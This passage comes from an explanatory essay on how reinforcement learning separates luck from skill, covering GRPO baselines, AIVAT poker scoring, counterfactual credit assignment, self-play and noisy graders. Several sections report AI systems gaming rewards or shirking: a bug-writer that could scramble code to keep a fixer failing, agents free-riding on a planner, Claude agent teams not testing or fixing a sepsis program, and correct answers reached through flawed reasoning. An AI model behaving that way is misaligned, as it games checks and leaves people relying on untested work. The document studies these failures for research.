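The average push is +0.075, which is in the right direction, but 35% of single runs push the wrong way. The standard deviation is 0.20, so it takes about 30 runs for the average push to stand two standard errors above zero. A poor baseline, such as 0 instead of 0.75, would leave the average push at +0.075 but more than double the standard deviation, to 0.43, so the trainer would need more runs.

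In practice, training can tolerate a lot of luck. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors, some of which tested purely random errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the averaging argument doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will succeed despite the noise. The argument also doesn't apply to errors that a policy can learn to trigger, because those errors are no longer random.

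Some researchers have rewarded models completely at random. The average push should then be zero, yet one study in Gupta and Joshi's review reported a gain of 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes two competing explanations. The first is that clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far an update can change an action's probability, may limit upward and downward pushes unequally. The pushes would then no longer cancel, and training could amplify answers the model was already likely to give. Other researchers attribute the gains to flaws in the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse. Several other model families showed no comparable gains, so the result is probably specific to particular models and settings.

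### Small groups

With few runs, luck can easily reverse a comparison. Suppose careful drafts succeed 90% of the time and careless drafts 60%, and a trainer compares one of each, learning only when exactly one succeeds. The careful draft wins with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the careless one with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the careless draft wins one in seven of the comparisons that aren't tied. With four drafts of each kind, the careless drafts still win 8% of the comparisons that aren't tied.

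Developers often train language models on samples of about this size. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek-R1 made popular, the model answers the same prompt several times and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. According to *CoRPO* (2025), a group typically contains 4 to 16 answers.

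Without the division by $\sigma$, luck still averages out. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves that including an answer's own reward in the baseline multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the size of the group. With eight answers, the average update is an eighth too small but in the right direction. Leaving the answer's own reward out of the baseline removes this error. The proof doesn't extend to the version with $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ also depends on the answer's own reward.

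Suppose the writer produces eight careful drafts for one task. Each has a 90% chance of success, so the group has a 57% chance of containing both successes and failures. If exactly one draft fails, it gets an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35. Since all eight are equally careful, the pushes for and against care cancel out, but training still pushes the writer strongly away from whatever wording the unlucky draft used.

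Sakib observed almost exactly this rate when training a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. The grader randomly marked 10% of the model's correct results as failures, and rewards differed in 55.8% of the groups where all eight attempts were correct. In other training runs, the grader was accurate but the agent's tools sometimes failed. The particular faults an agent encountered accounted for 33–38% of the variance in its rewards at the start of training and 44–53% at the end, perhaps because a better agent fails less often through its own mistakes.

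One remedy is to give all eight attempts the same faults, so that none of them looks better just because its tools worked. This resembles relative performance evaluation, which removes the luck that competing workers share. In Sakib's measurements, sharing faults reduced the variance of the basic update by 40–63% for tool faults and 21–30% for grading errors. But when a shared fault ruins all eight attempts, their rewards are identical and the group provides no comparison. Sakib also constructs a case in which sharing luck more than doubles the variance of the update.

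The evidence that sharing luck improves learning is weaker. In the tool-fault experiment, agents trained with shared luck finished with a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for the others, but each method had only three training runs. Neither this experiment nor the grading-error experiment met Sakib's preregistered standard for faster learning.

A group with identical rewards produces no update, so the model learns only from mixed groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the baseline, the group's average reward, is skewed in those groups. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a mixed group of eight must still contain at least one correct answer, so its average can't be below 12.5%. Across all mixed groups, the average is 17.6%. Because the baseline is too high on hard questions, correct answers to them receive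 too little credit. On easy questions it is too low, so wrong answers receive too small a penalty.

This skew is less serious than the paper's title suggests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased across all groups. Groups with identical rewards contribute zero, so the average update from the mixed groups, before the division by $\sigma$, still points in the right direction for each question. The skew may change how much one question counts relative to another, especially if the trainer replaces uniform groups with new ones. Yang and colleagues' correction, which gives hard questions more weight, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but hard questions may deserve more weight for reasons unrelated to the skew.

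Graded rewards allow a more obvious error. Suppose a model's answers to a question score 0.6 on average, but one group of answers averages 0.4. An answer in that group that scores 0.5 is below the model's average but still gets a positive advantage. *CoRPO* points out that answers are overrated in this way in about half of all groups. They are underrated in the other half, so the errors cancel over many groups, but they may not cancel if each question is used only a few times in training.

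### Keeping only the winners

A trainer can also collect many runs, keep the successes and teach the model to imitate them. For the writer in the example, 40% of those successes are careless drafts. If it then writes in those proportions and the trainer repeats the process, the careless share of successes falls to 31% in the second round and 23% in the third, so repeated copying works, but slowly. If a developer copies only once from a fixed collection of successes, the writer still produces 40% careless drafts. That developer has also discarded the failures, which were better evidence because 80% of them came from careless drafts.

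Sampling luck also determines which good methods survive. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of $N$ answers produces an update without including any example of a rare but correct method:

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance that an answer is correct and $\tau$ is the chance that it is correct and uses the rare method. If half of all answers are correct and one in 20 is correct and uses the rare method, then 45% of groups of two, 66% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 32 produce an update without including the rare method. Groups of two often produce no update, while groups of 32 usually include the rare method. Groups of eight, a common choice, are the worst of the three because they most often reinforce the familiar solution when no correct answer in the group uses the rare one.

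The effect also appears in trained models. Plyusov and colleagues found that increasing the group size from two to eight made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. They then reduced the weight of groups in which most answers were correct. With groups of eight, this raised one model's average 256-attempt score on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra sampling.

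Picking the top scorer from many candidates, such as agents, prompts or saved versions of a model, also rewards luck. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 75% and a developer tests each on 100 separate tasks, the top version will score about 83% on average. The choice does no harm here because all 20 are equally good, but the winner's score is about eight points above its true success rate.

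Luck does more harm when weak candidates outnumber strong ones. Suppose a careful writer succeeds on 90% of tasks and a careless one on 60%, and a developer tests each on five tasks. The careless writer scores higher 6% of the time. If there are ten careless writers, at least one beats the careful writer 26% of the time, and the careful writer finishes alone in first place only 27% of the time. Retesting the winner on new tasks gives an unbiased estimate of its ability, but the developer may already have discarded the better candidate.

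Differences between training runs make the choice even harder. When Sakib repeated one run on different hardware, its average success rate over training rose from 0.852 to 0.902. In the experiment that included that run, the two training methods differed by only 0.003 on average. One repetition isn't enough to tell whether the hardware or chance caused the rise, but anyone who chose a method by its best run could easily have picked the luckier one.

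### Subtracting luck from a poker score

Poker players face the same problem when working out who is better. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, devised a score that needs far fewer hands to measure who is better.

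The method starts with the actual winnings and looks at each event whose odds are known. These events include cards dealt at random and the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, because good poker strategies choose partly at random. For each event, the evaluator estimates the player's expected winnings after every possible outcome and averages those estimates using the known odds. The difference between the estimate for what actually happened and this average is luck, and the evaluator subtracts it. In a simplified form, the adjusted score is

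$$\hat{v} = v - \sum_k \Big[u_k(o_k) - \sum_a p_k(a)\,u_k(a)\Big]$$

where $v$ is the actual winnings, $o_k$ is the outcome of event $k$, $p_k(a)$ is the known probability of outcome $a$, and $u_k(a)$ is the estimated value of the game after it.

Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Player 1 holds a queen and player 2 a king. Both check, which means that neither bets, and a jack appears as the shared card. Player 1 checks again, player 2 bets, and player 1 calls and loses 5 chips. Folding would have cost only 1 chip. With invented estimates for player 1, and assuming she always checks in this position, the hand goes as follows:

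| Event | Estimate before | Estimate after | Luck to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets a queen, player 2 a king | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A jack appears | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Player 2 bets | −2 | −3 | None, as the odds are unknown |
| Player 1 calls (she folds half the time) | −3 | −5 | −2 |

The shared card could have been one of the two jacks (estimate −2 each), the other queen (+5) or the other king (−3), so the average estimate before it appeared was −0.5. The luck adds up to −4, so player 1's adjusted score is −5 + 4 = −1. The remaining one-chip loss comes from player 2's bet. It stays in the score because the evaluator has no information about how often player 2 bets in this position.

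Bad estimates remove less luck, but they don't bias the adjusted score. The evaluator compares the real outcome with an average weighted by the same odds that produced it, so each subtraction is zero on average.

The full method also uses the fact that an opponent can't see player 1's cards and would have acted the same way whatever she held. It replaces the actual winnings with an average over the hands $W$ that would have looked identical to the opponent:

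$$\frac{\sum_{z \in W} \pi_a(z)\,v(z)}{\sum_{z \in W} \pi_a(z)}$$

The weight $\pi_a(z)$ is the probability that the cards and the known player's choices would produce hand $z$. It averages the luck terms in the same way.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, this reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. Correcting only for the cards reduced it to 21.3, so most of the reduction came from knowing one player's strategy. In Leduc hold'em, with nearly perfect estimates and both strategies known, almost all the variance disappeared. When one player instead called or raised at random, so that the estimates no longer fitted the game, the reduction was 48–75%.

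Subtracting luck can change the apparent winner. Over 10,000 hands, the poker program Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT subtracted luck, the result was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows how this correction can be abused. Kim and Sandholm tuned the value estimates after seeing the hands and "proved" that each of the 14 players had won, then used different tuning to "prove" that each had lost. The guarantee against bias holds only if the evaluator fixes the estimates before looking at the results. Kim and Sandholm know of no published application that broke this rule.

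Kim and Sandholm also give less weight to hands for which the estimates are uncertain. This reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. But the raw winnings had a standard error of only 88, and compared with them the method needs about 27% fewer hands. The weights can bring back bias if the uncertain hands tend to be unusually good or bad for a player, although they estimate that the bias was small here.

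Even an adjusted score may not settle which candidate is best. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models expert poker advice and tested them on a benchmark that uses AIVAT. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 80 ± 29 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 87 ± 64. The difference is much smaller than the margins of error, so these scores give almost no basis for choosing between the two models.

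The same subtraction would work for the writer if the trainer knew the checker's odds. When the checker rescues a careless draft, the raw reward is 1, but the expected reward before the rescue was 0.6, so the trainer subtracts 0.4 of luck. When the rescue fails, the trainer adds 0.6. Every careless draft then scores 0.6 and every careful one 0.9, and every run pushes the writer toward care by 0.075, which was only the average push before the subtraction. The subtraction removes the noise, but careless drafts still get credit for the checker's usual 60% success rate.

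### Baselines that use hindsight

In tasks other than games, trainers often don't know the odds of chance events. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by putting information from later in the run into the baseline. In its example, Alice plays badly in a football match, but her team wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary baseline is 0.5, the team's chance of winning with an average teammate, so the win rewards Alice's mistakes. When the baseline accounts for Megan's skill, it rises to almost 1, and Alice's advantage falls to almost 0, so her mistakes earn little reward. The result still doesn't teach her which actions were mistakes.

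The formula is Williams's rule with a baseline $V(s,\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is something the trainer learns later:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r - V(s,\Phi)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This is unbiased if $\Phi$ is independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acted.

Suppose half of the writer's tasks are easy, and every draft succeeds on them. On the hard tasks, careful drafts succeed 80% of the time and careless drafts 20%, which keeps the overall rates at 90% and 60%. The writer can't tell the tasks apart in advance, but the trainer can afterwards, so the baseline is 1 for easy tasks and 0.5 for hard ones. A careless draft on an easy task now earns 0 instead of +0.25. On a hard task, it earns +0.5 20% of the time and −0.5 otherwise. The average for careless drafts across both kinds of task is still −0.15.

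Now suppose the baseline depends on whether the checker found a draft careless, and the checker always gets this right, even when it can't repair the draft. The baseline is 0.6 for careless drafts and 0.9 for careful ones. A careless draft earns +0.4 in 60% of cases and −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages to zero. Careful drafts also average zero, so the writer learns nothing. Because the checker's finding depends on the writer's choice, subtracting this baseline removes the effect of that choice along with the luck. Mesnard and colleagues call the result a form of "learned helplessness", because the agent treats the outcome as pure chance.

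A trainer can therefore use Megan's ability in the baseline, but not how hard she had to work to make up for Alice's mistakes. To enforce this, Mesnard and colleagues train one network to summarise the run and another to guess the agent's action from the summary. They penalise the first network for including information that helps the other network guess the action. A trainer can also use a summary that reveals something about the action by applying a mathematical correction, but the correction adds noise.

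One test used a game where an agent must pick up a key, collect apples in a second room, then open a door for a reward of 1. In the noisy version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, so luck with the apples affects the total reward far more than opening the door does. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the hindsight method solved the task quickly. When apples were always worth 1, both methods succeeded. In a simpler test with very little noise, the hindsight method did worse than the standard one, because some information about the action leaked into its baseline and part of the agent's own success was treated as luck.

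### Would the reward have come anyway?

Another way to separate luck from skill is to work backwards from the reward and ask how much more likely a particular action made it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, introduced this approach. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, developed it into a method called COCOA, short for Counterfactual Contribution Analysis. For an action $a$ in situation $s$ and a later rewarding outcome $u$, the contribution is

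$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The numerator is the probability that the agent took action $a$, given that the outcome followed. If that probability is higher than the action's usual probability, the action made the outcome more likely and gets positive credit. If the outcome would have been just as likely anyway, the action gets zero credit.

The writer is careless half the time but produced only 40% of the successes that way, so carelessness contributes 0.4/0.5 − 1 = −0.2 to a success. Care contributes +0.2. COCOA adjusts the probability of every possible action, including those the agent didn't take, so after a success it pushes the writer toward care by 0.1, even if the successful draft was careless. After a failure the reward is 0, so there is no push. The average push is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, the same as for Williams's rule, but its standard deviation is about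 a fifth as large.

The description of the outcome must leave out irrelevant detail. If the outcome is described as "a success that began with a careless draft" instead of "a success", the probability of carelessness given the outcome is 1, and carelessness gets a contribution of +1, which puts all the luck back in the update. Meulemans and colleagues show that the 2019 method has this flaw, because it measures contributions to the exact state the agent reached, and that state often records what the agent did earlier. In a version of the key-and-door game, the 2019 method learned barely better than a basic method with no baseline. COCOA learned to fetch the key, and its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance to the door grew.

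But COCOA has to learn its contributions from experience, and errors in them can bias the update. Its description of outcomes can also be too coarse. When an apple had the same value as the treasure behind the door, the version of COCOA that identified outcomes only by their reward confused the two and performed worse. A version that learned to recognise the rewarding objects did not have this problem.

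COCOA's contributions are averages, so they don't hold the luck of a particular run fixed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, hold it fixed by replaying the run with some actions changed and reusing the original random events wherever the replay reaches the same situation and action. Luck that affects both versions equally then cancels out. They compare methods on a task with a skill branch, where the last action decides the reward, and a luck branch, where a coin flip does. Of the methods tested, only theirs gave the first action more credit for leading to the skill branch, and only theirs and the ordinary advantage gave the last action zero credit on the luck branch.

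Whether the other methods are wrong about the first action depends partly on how "wrong" is defined. An agent that still acts at random wins half the time on either branch, so its first choice does not yet affect its average reward. The choice matters only once the agent has learned what to do on the skill branch.

Replaying a run is harder for an agent that browses the web or works with people. Zhang describes a method for language-model agents that swaps one turn for a default and compares the actual reward with the estimated reward for the altered run. A language model usually predicts how the altered run would have gone, and the estimate depends on which default the trainer picks. Zhang also warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish luck from causal contribution. If the actual result biases the model's prediction, the estimate will contain some of the luck that the trainer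 wanted to remove.

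## What does an agent learn from opponents' and teammates' mistakes?

If another agent keeps making the same mistake during training, the effect on reward doesn't average out as the effect of chance does. Actions that exploit the mistake earn more reward on average, so the learning agent comes to rely on it.

### A trap that beats weak opponents

Suppose a game-playing agent can either set a trap or play soundly. The trap wins (+1) if the opponent blunders and loses (−1) otherwise. Sound play is worth 0.2 on average against any opponent. If the opponent blunders with probability $b$, the trap is worth

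$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times (-1) = 2b - 1$$

so it is the better choice only if blunders exceed 60%.

| Opponent's blunder rate | Value of the trap | Value of sound play |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 60% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 20% | −0.6 | +0.2 |

An agent that trains against opponents who blunder 70% of the time therefore learns to set the trap, because the reward accurately reflects how well the trap works against them. If it later sets the trap against opponents who blunder 20% of the time, it loses 0.6 per game on average when it could have gained 0.2.

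The agent would still prefer the trap even if a trainer who knew that opponents blunder 70% of the time removed luck from the reward by replacing every win and loss with the average result, 0.4.

More training against the stronger opponents would eventually correct the habit, but it could take a long time. If the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of setting the trap, and currently sets it with probability $p$, the average push on that number is

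$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{trap}} - Q_{\text{sound}})$$

where each $Q$ is the average reward for that choice. When the agent sets the trap 99% of the time, the push toward sound play is 25 times weaker than at even odds, because the agent so rarely tries anything else.

### When exploiting mistakes is the goal

If the agent's future opponents will also blunder 70% of the time, the trap is the right choice, and sound play gives up half the available reward. Some developers deliberately train agents to exploit such mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent meant to go beyond a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game like poker, no opponent can beat a Nash equilibrium strategy on average, but the strategy doesn't take full advantage of weak players. The agent trains against a league of highly rated players, deliberately weak players modelled on common human types, and frozen copies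 of its earlier versions.

Ideally, an agent would exploit only the opponents who blunder often. Suppose half of its opponents blunder 70% of the time and the other half 20%. Always setting the trap earns −0.1 on average, and always playing soundly earns 0.2. If the agent could recognise the weak opponents, perhaps from earlier games, and set the trap only for them, it would earn 0.3.

An agent that can't tell its opponents apart must use one strategy against them all, and the best choice depends on how the developer scores results. Against nine weak opponents and one strong one, the trap earns an average of 0.3 per game, compared with 0.2 for sound play. But sound play comes out ahead against all ten opponents, while the trap does so against only nine. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports the same conflict in a card game, based on 1.33 million games between trained agents, language models and simple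 baseline players. The agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. Some training methods produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, and others produced agents that narrowly beat every opponent.

### Opponents that learn

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each update treats the opponent's moves as a fixed part of the environment, even though the opponent is the same model. The agent therefore still learns to exploit its current opponent's mistakes. But the copy that falls into the trap is also rewarded whenever it finds the right reply, so its blunder rate should fall. Once that rate is below 60%, setting the trap no longer increases the agent's expected reward.

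In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. The model that played only against the fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games at training step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won 51–52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

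Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against a fixed opponent was exploiting that opponent's habits instead of continuing to learn. The win rates alone can't show this, because a model that was getting better at the games would also beat a fixed opponent more often. Stronger evidence comes from broader tests, where training against fixed opponents led to gains that were smaller than those from self-play and that levelled off. Self-play on all three games raised one small model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. But the smaller gains from fixed opponents may have another explanation, since a model that loses every game at the start has no wins to learn from.

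Later work suggests that self-play may account for only a small part of such gains. *GAMESMITH* extended the approach to 29 families of games and increased a model's average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 64.9%. Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model's games, which raised the score to 62.5%. The model's own self-play added the last 2.4 percentage points.

Training against the opponent that an agent will face might at least seem the best way to beat that opponent. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found otherwise in a four-player card game, where an average player wins 25% of the time. The table shows how often agents beat three copies of a rule-based player after training against different opponents:

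| Opponents during training | Win rate against the rule-based player |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the agent | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions of the agent | 40.6% |
| Only the rule-based player | 37.8% |

Patwa suggests that the rule-based player steers games into a narrow range of situations, and that training against earlier versions wastes time on "stale mistakes" that the agent can already beat. But the agent learned from all four seats in self-play and only one against the rule-based player, so self-play gave it about four times as many decisions in the same number of games, which might explain the gap. Each result also comes from a single training run. With enough training, an agent that faced only the rule-based player should exploit it at least as well as any other agent.

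Self-play also can't correct mistakes that never come up in it. If no copy of the agent sets a particular trap, none of them learns the reply. *PopGen* (2026) shows how narrow the range of partners can be, even when they are trained separately. In one task, two agents had to choose the same landmark out of four. Groups of four separately trained agents covered only 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in one group all four chose the same one. In a cooking game, the agents mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or served the soup, so a new agent trained with them would seldom see a partner do those jobs. Developers of game-playing systems have tried to widen the range by sampling opponents from a larger population. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), this helps prevent collapse into narrow strategies.

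### Rewarding one player for the other's failures

Some training methods reward one player directly when the other fails. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one language model play two roles, a bug-writer that plants bugs in real software and a fixer that tries to repair them. If the fixer succeeds in some but not all of its attempts, the bug-writer's reward is $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the share that succeed. If the fixer always succeeds or always fails, the reward is −0.8. The bug-writer gets 0.775 for a bug that the fixer solves once in eight attempts, but only 0.1 for one that it solves half the time.

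In theory, a bug-writer could earn this reward without teaching the fixer anything. Wei and colleagues describe a bug-writer that makes the program fail at random and scrambles the code so that the fixer can't find the cause. The fixer would then keep failing at the rate that earns the bug-writer its reward, no matter what the fixer learned.

This didn't happen in their experiment. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and did better than a version trained on human-written tasks. Removing the fixer's success rate from the bug-writer's reward made almost no difference, so the incentive to cause failures was probably too weak to help or harm much. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and stopping self-play before the bug-writer discovers such tricks.

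### Relying on a teammate

A good teammate can create the same kind of dependence as a bad opponent. In the writer and checker example, suppose careful drafts succeed 90% of the time but require extra computation that lowers the writer's reward by 0.2, so they earn 0.7 on average. If the checker repairs enough careless drafts for 75% of them to succeed, they earn 0.75 on average and the writer learns to be careless. If the writer later works alone and only 20% of its careless drafts succeed, it earns 0.2 on average, when careful drafts would still have earned about 0.7.

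*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists such free-riding among five recurring failures in training teams. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* measured it in pairs where one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After training on a shared final reward, the reasoning agent often left its turns blank or copied the planner, and the pair's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructions to avoid trivial replies raised the score to 75.6, and a new training method raised it to 78.4.

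A competent partner was one cause of the laziness, and the training method was another. The original method divides each run's update by its number of turns, so each turn of a successful two-turn run is reinforced twice as strongly as a turn in an equally successful four-turn run. Runs with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so this rewards laziness. The paper argues that short runs also get smaller penalties after failures, but the same division should make the penalty for each turn larger. Removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

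Language models also free-ride without this kind of training. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of agents paid into a pool that had to reach a target. Most models paid less when Grok 4.20, a generous contributor, filled more of the other seats. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying once the pool reached the target, which is sensible if extra money achieves nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna paid less from the start, which is riskier because the other players might not make up the difference.

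### Hidden gifts

A reward can also depend on a teammate's help that the agent never sees. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call such help a hidden gift. Their example is a neighbour who leaves a parking space free for you while you are out.

In one task, two agents move around a grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors open. To open both, whoever uses the key first must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. Dropping the key brings no immediate reward, and it leads to the larger reward only if the partner has already learned to use the key.

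Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, including several designed to divide credit within teams. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With four of them, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. With two others, the agents learned to open their own doors but almost never gave up the key afterwards. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

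Telling each agent what it had just done helped only with the simplest method, basic policy-gradient learning. These agents had some memory, so they could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. They still couldn't see their partner's gifts. Their success also varied widely, which Malenfant and Richards attribute to the shared reward depending on a partner whose policy keeps changing.

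Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the update to account for this. The version that worked best, which they call self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, on the assumption that both agents should end up behaving alike. In the 2026 version of their paper, they compare it with LOLA, an older method that uses the partner's policy to anticipate how the partner will learn. Both reached similar typical success rates, but self-correction was more stable. It requires the designer to know in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is shared. The results come from one small game with two agents that couldn't talk to each other, and a message such as "I left you the key" might make the problem much easier.

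### Do agents check less when they work in teams?

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each expects someone else to do it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models. In one task, a project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both.

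Teams tended to catch fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. They often stayed within their assigned part of the work, which is reasonable for each agent but can leave nobody responsible for the result.

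To estimate how much this behaviour mattered, Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs across all five models. A single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program reduced the gap to 18 points, and adjusting for whether anyone noticed harm reduced it to 17. When they also adjusted for whether anyone attempted a fix, the gap fell to 4 points.

Outcome bias may have affected this estimate. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the agents' behaviour and showed it each program's results before the transcripts. They instructed it not to reason backwards from the result and to support every label with a quotation. Even so, a judge that has seen that a program missed most of its patients may be less likely to count a minor change as an attempted fix. That label accounts for most of the reduction in the gap, so the labelling would be worth repeating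 without revealing the results.

In a second task, where agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Less checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Peer review didn't reliably help in either task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

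These teams used models that were already trained, so the experiment doesn't show that shared rewards taught the models to check less. Training on a shared reward could still make the problem worse.

### Learning when someone else may have changed the result

People can learn less from a result if they think someone else caused it. Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, tested this in two experiments with 80 and 255 participants. Participants repeatedly chose between two mines and found either gold or rocks. In some territories, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced gold with rocks. In others, they knew that a tycoon sometimes added gold. Nobody told them when the bandit or tycoon had intervened.

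Players learned less from rocks in the bandit's territory and less from gold in the tycoon's. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, they still learned something from results they attributed to the bandit or tycoon. This makes sense, because they couldn't be sure those attributions were right.

Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, describe the learning rule behind this explanation:

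$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(r_t - V_t)\,\psi_t$$

Here $V$ is the player's estimate of a mine's value, $r$ is the result and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The extra factor $\psi$ is the probability that the result came from the mine and not from the bandit or tycoon. In their version of the game, the better mine produced gold 70% of the time and the bandit intervened in 30% of rounds. Gold in his territory must have come from the mine, so $\psi$ is 1. After rocks from the better mine,

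$$\psi = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 1} = 0.41$$

so a player who knows these odds should give the rocks less than half the usual weight.

This discount works because the bandit strikes equally often whichever mine the player chooses, but a checker's repairs depend on what the writer does. If the writer discounted every success that needed a repair, it would learn roughly how well its drafts would do without the checker, which is useful only if the writer might later work alone.

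Learners also don't always allow for the possibility that someone else caused a result, even when they know about it. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) gave a similar game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. Children aged 7 to 12 understood which characters tended to cause good or bad results, but their choices best fitted a rule that learned from every result at the same rate. Teenagers and adults generally learned less from results that the characters might have caused. Similarly, a language-model agent might be able to explain that its opponent blundered, but the standard training update would still reinforce the winning move in full.

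## What does an agent learn when the grader is wrong?

An agent usually still learns the task from a grader that makes random errors, but more slowly. If the grader reliably accepts one kind of bad work and the agent can produce it consistently, the agent may learn to produce that work instead of doing the task. Many real grading errors fall between these cases and inflate the agent's scores without doing much measurable harm, at least in small models and short training runs.

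The grader's mistakes are also distinct from the agent's luck. A verifier false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, whereas a flawed positive is a right answer that the agent reached through faulty reasoning, perhaps because two mistakes cancelled out. Better tests of the answer can remove false positives, but they can't detect flawed positives, because the answer is right.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

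In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solve mathematics problems, then used another model, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning behind the correct answers. Between 20% and 40% of the correct runs were flawed positives, in which the model reached the answer by, for example, guessing or skipping a necessary step.

When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an ordinary outcome reward, its accuracy rose but flawed positives stayed at around 30% of its correct runs. One might have expected that share to fall as the model improved, because flawed positives were most common on problems that a model seldom got right. But the reward was the same for sound and flawed solutions, so it did not directly favor sound ones.

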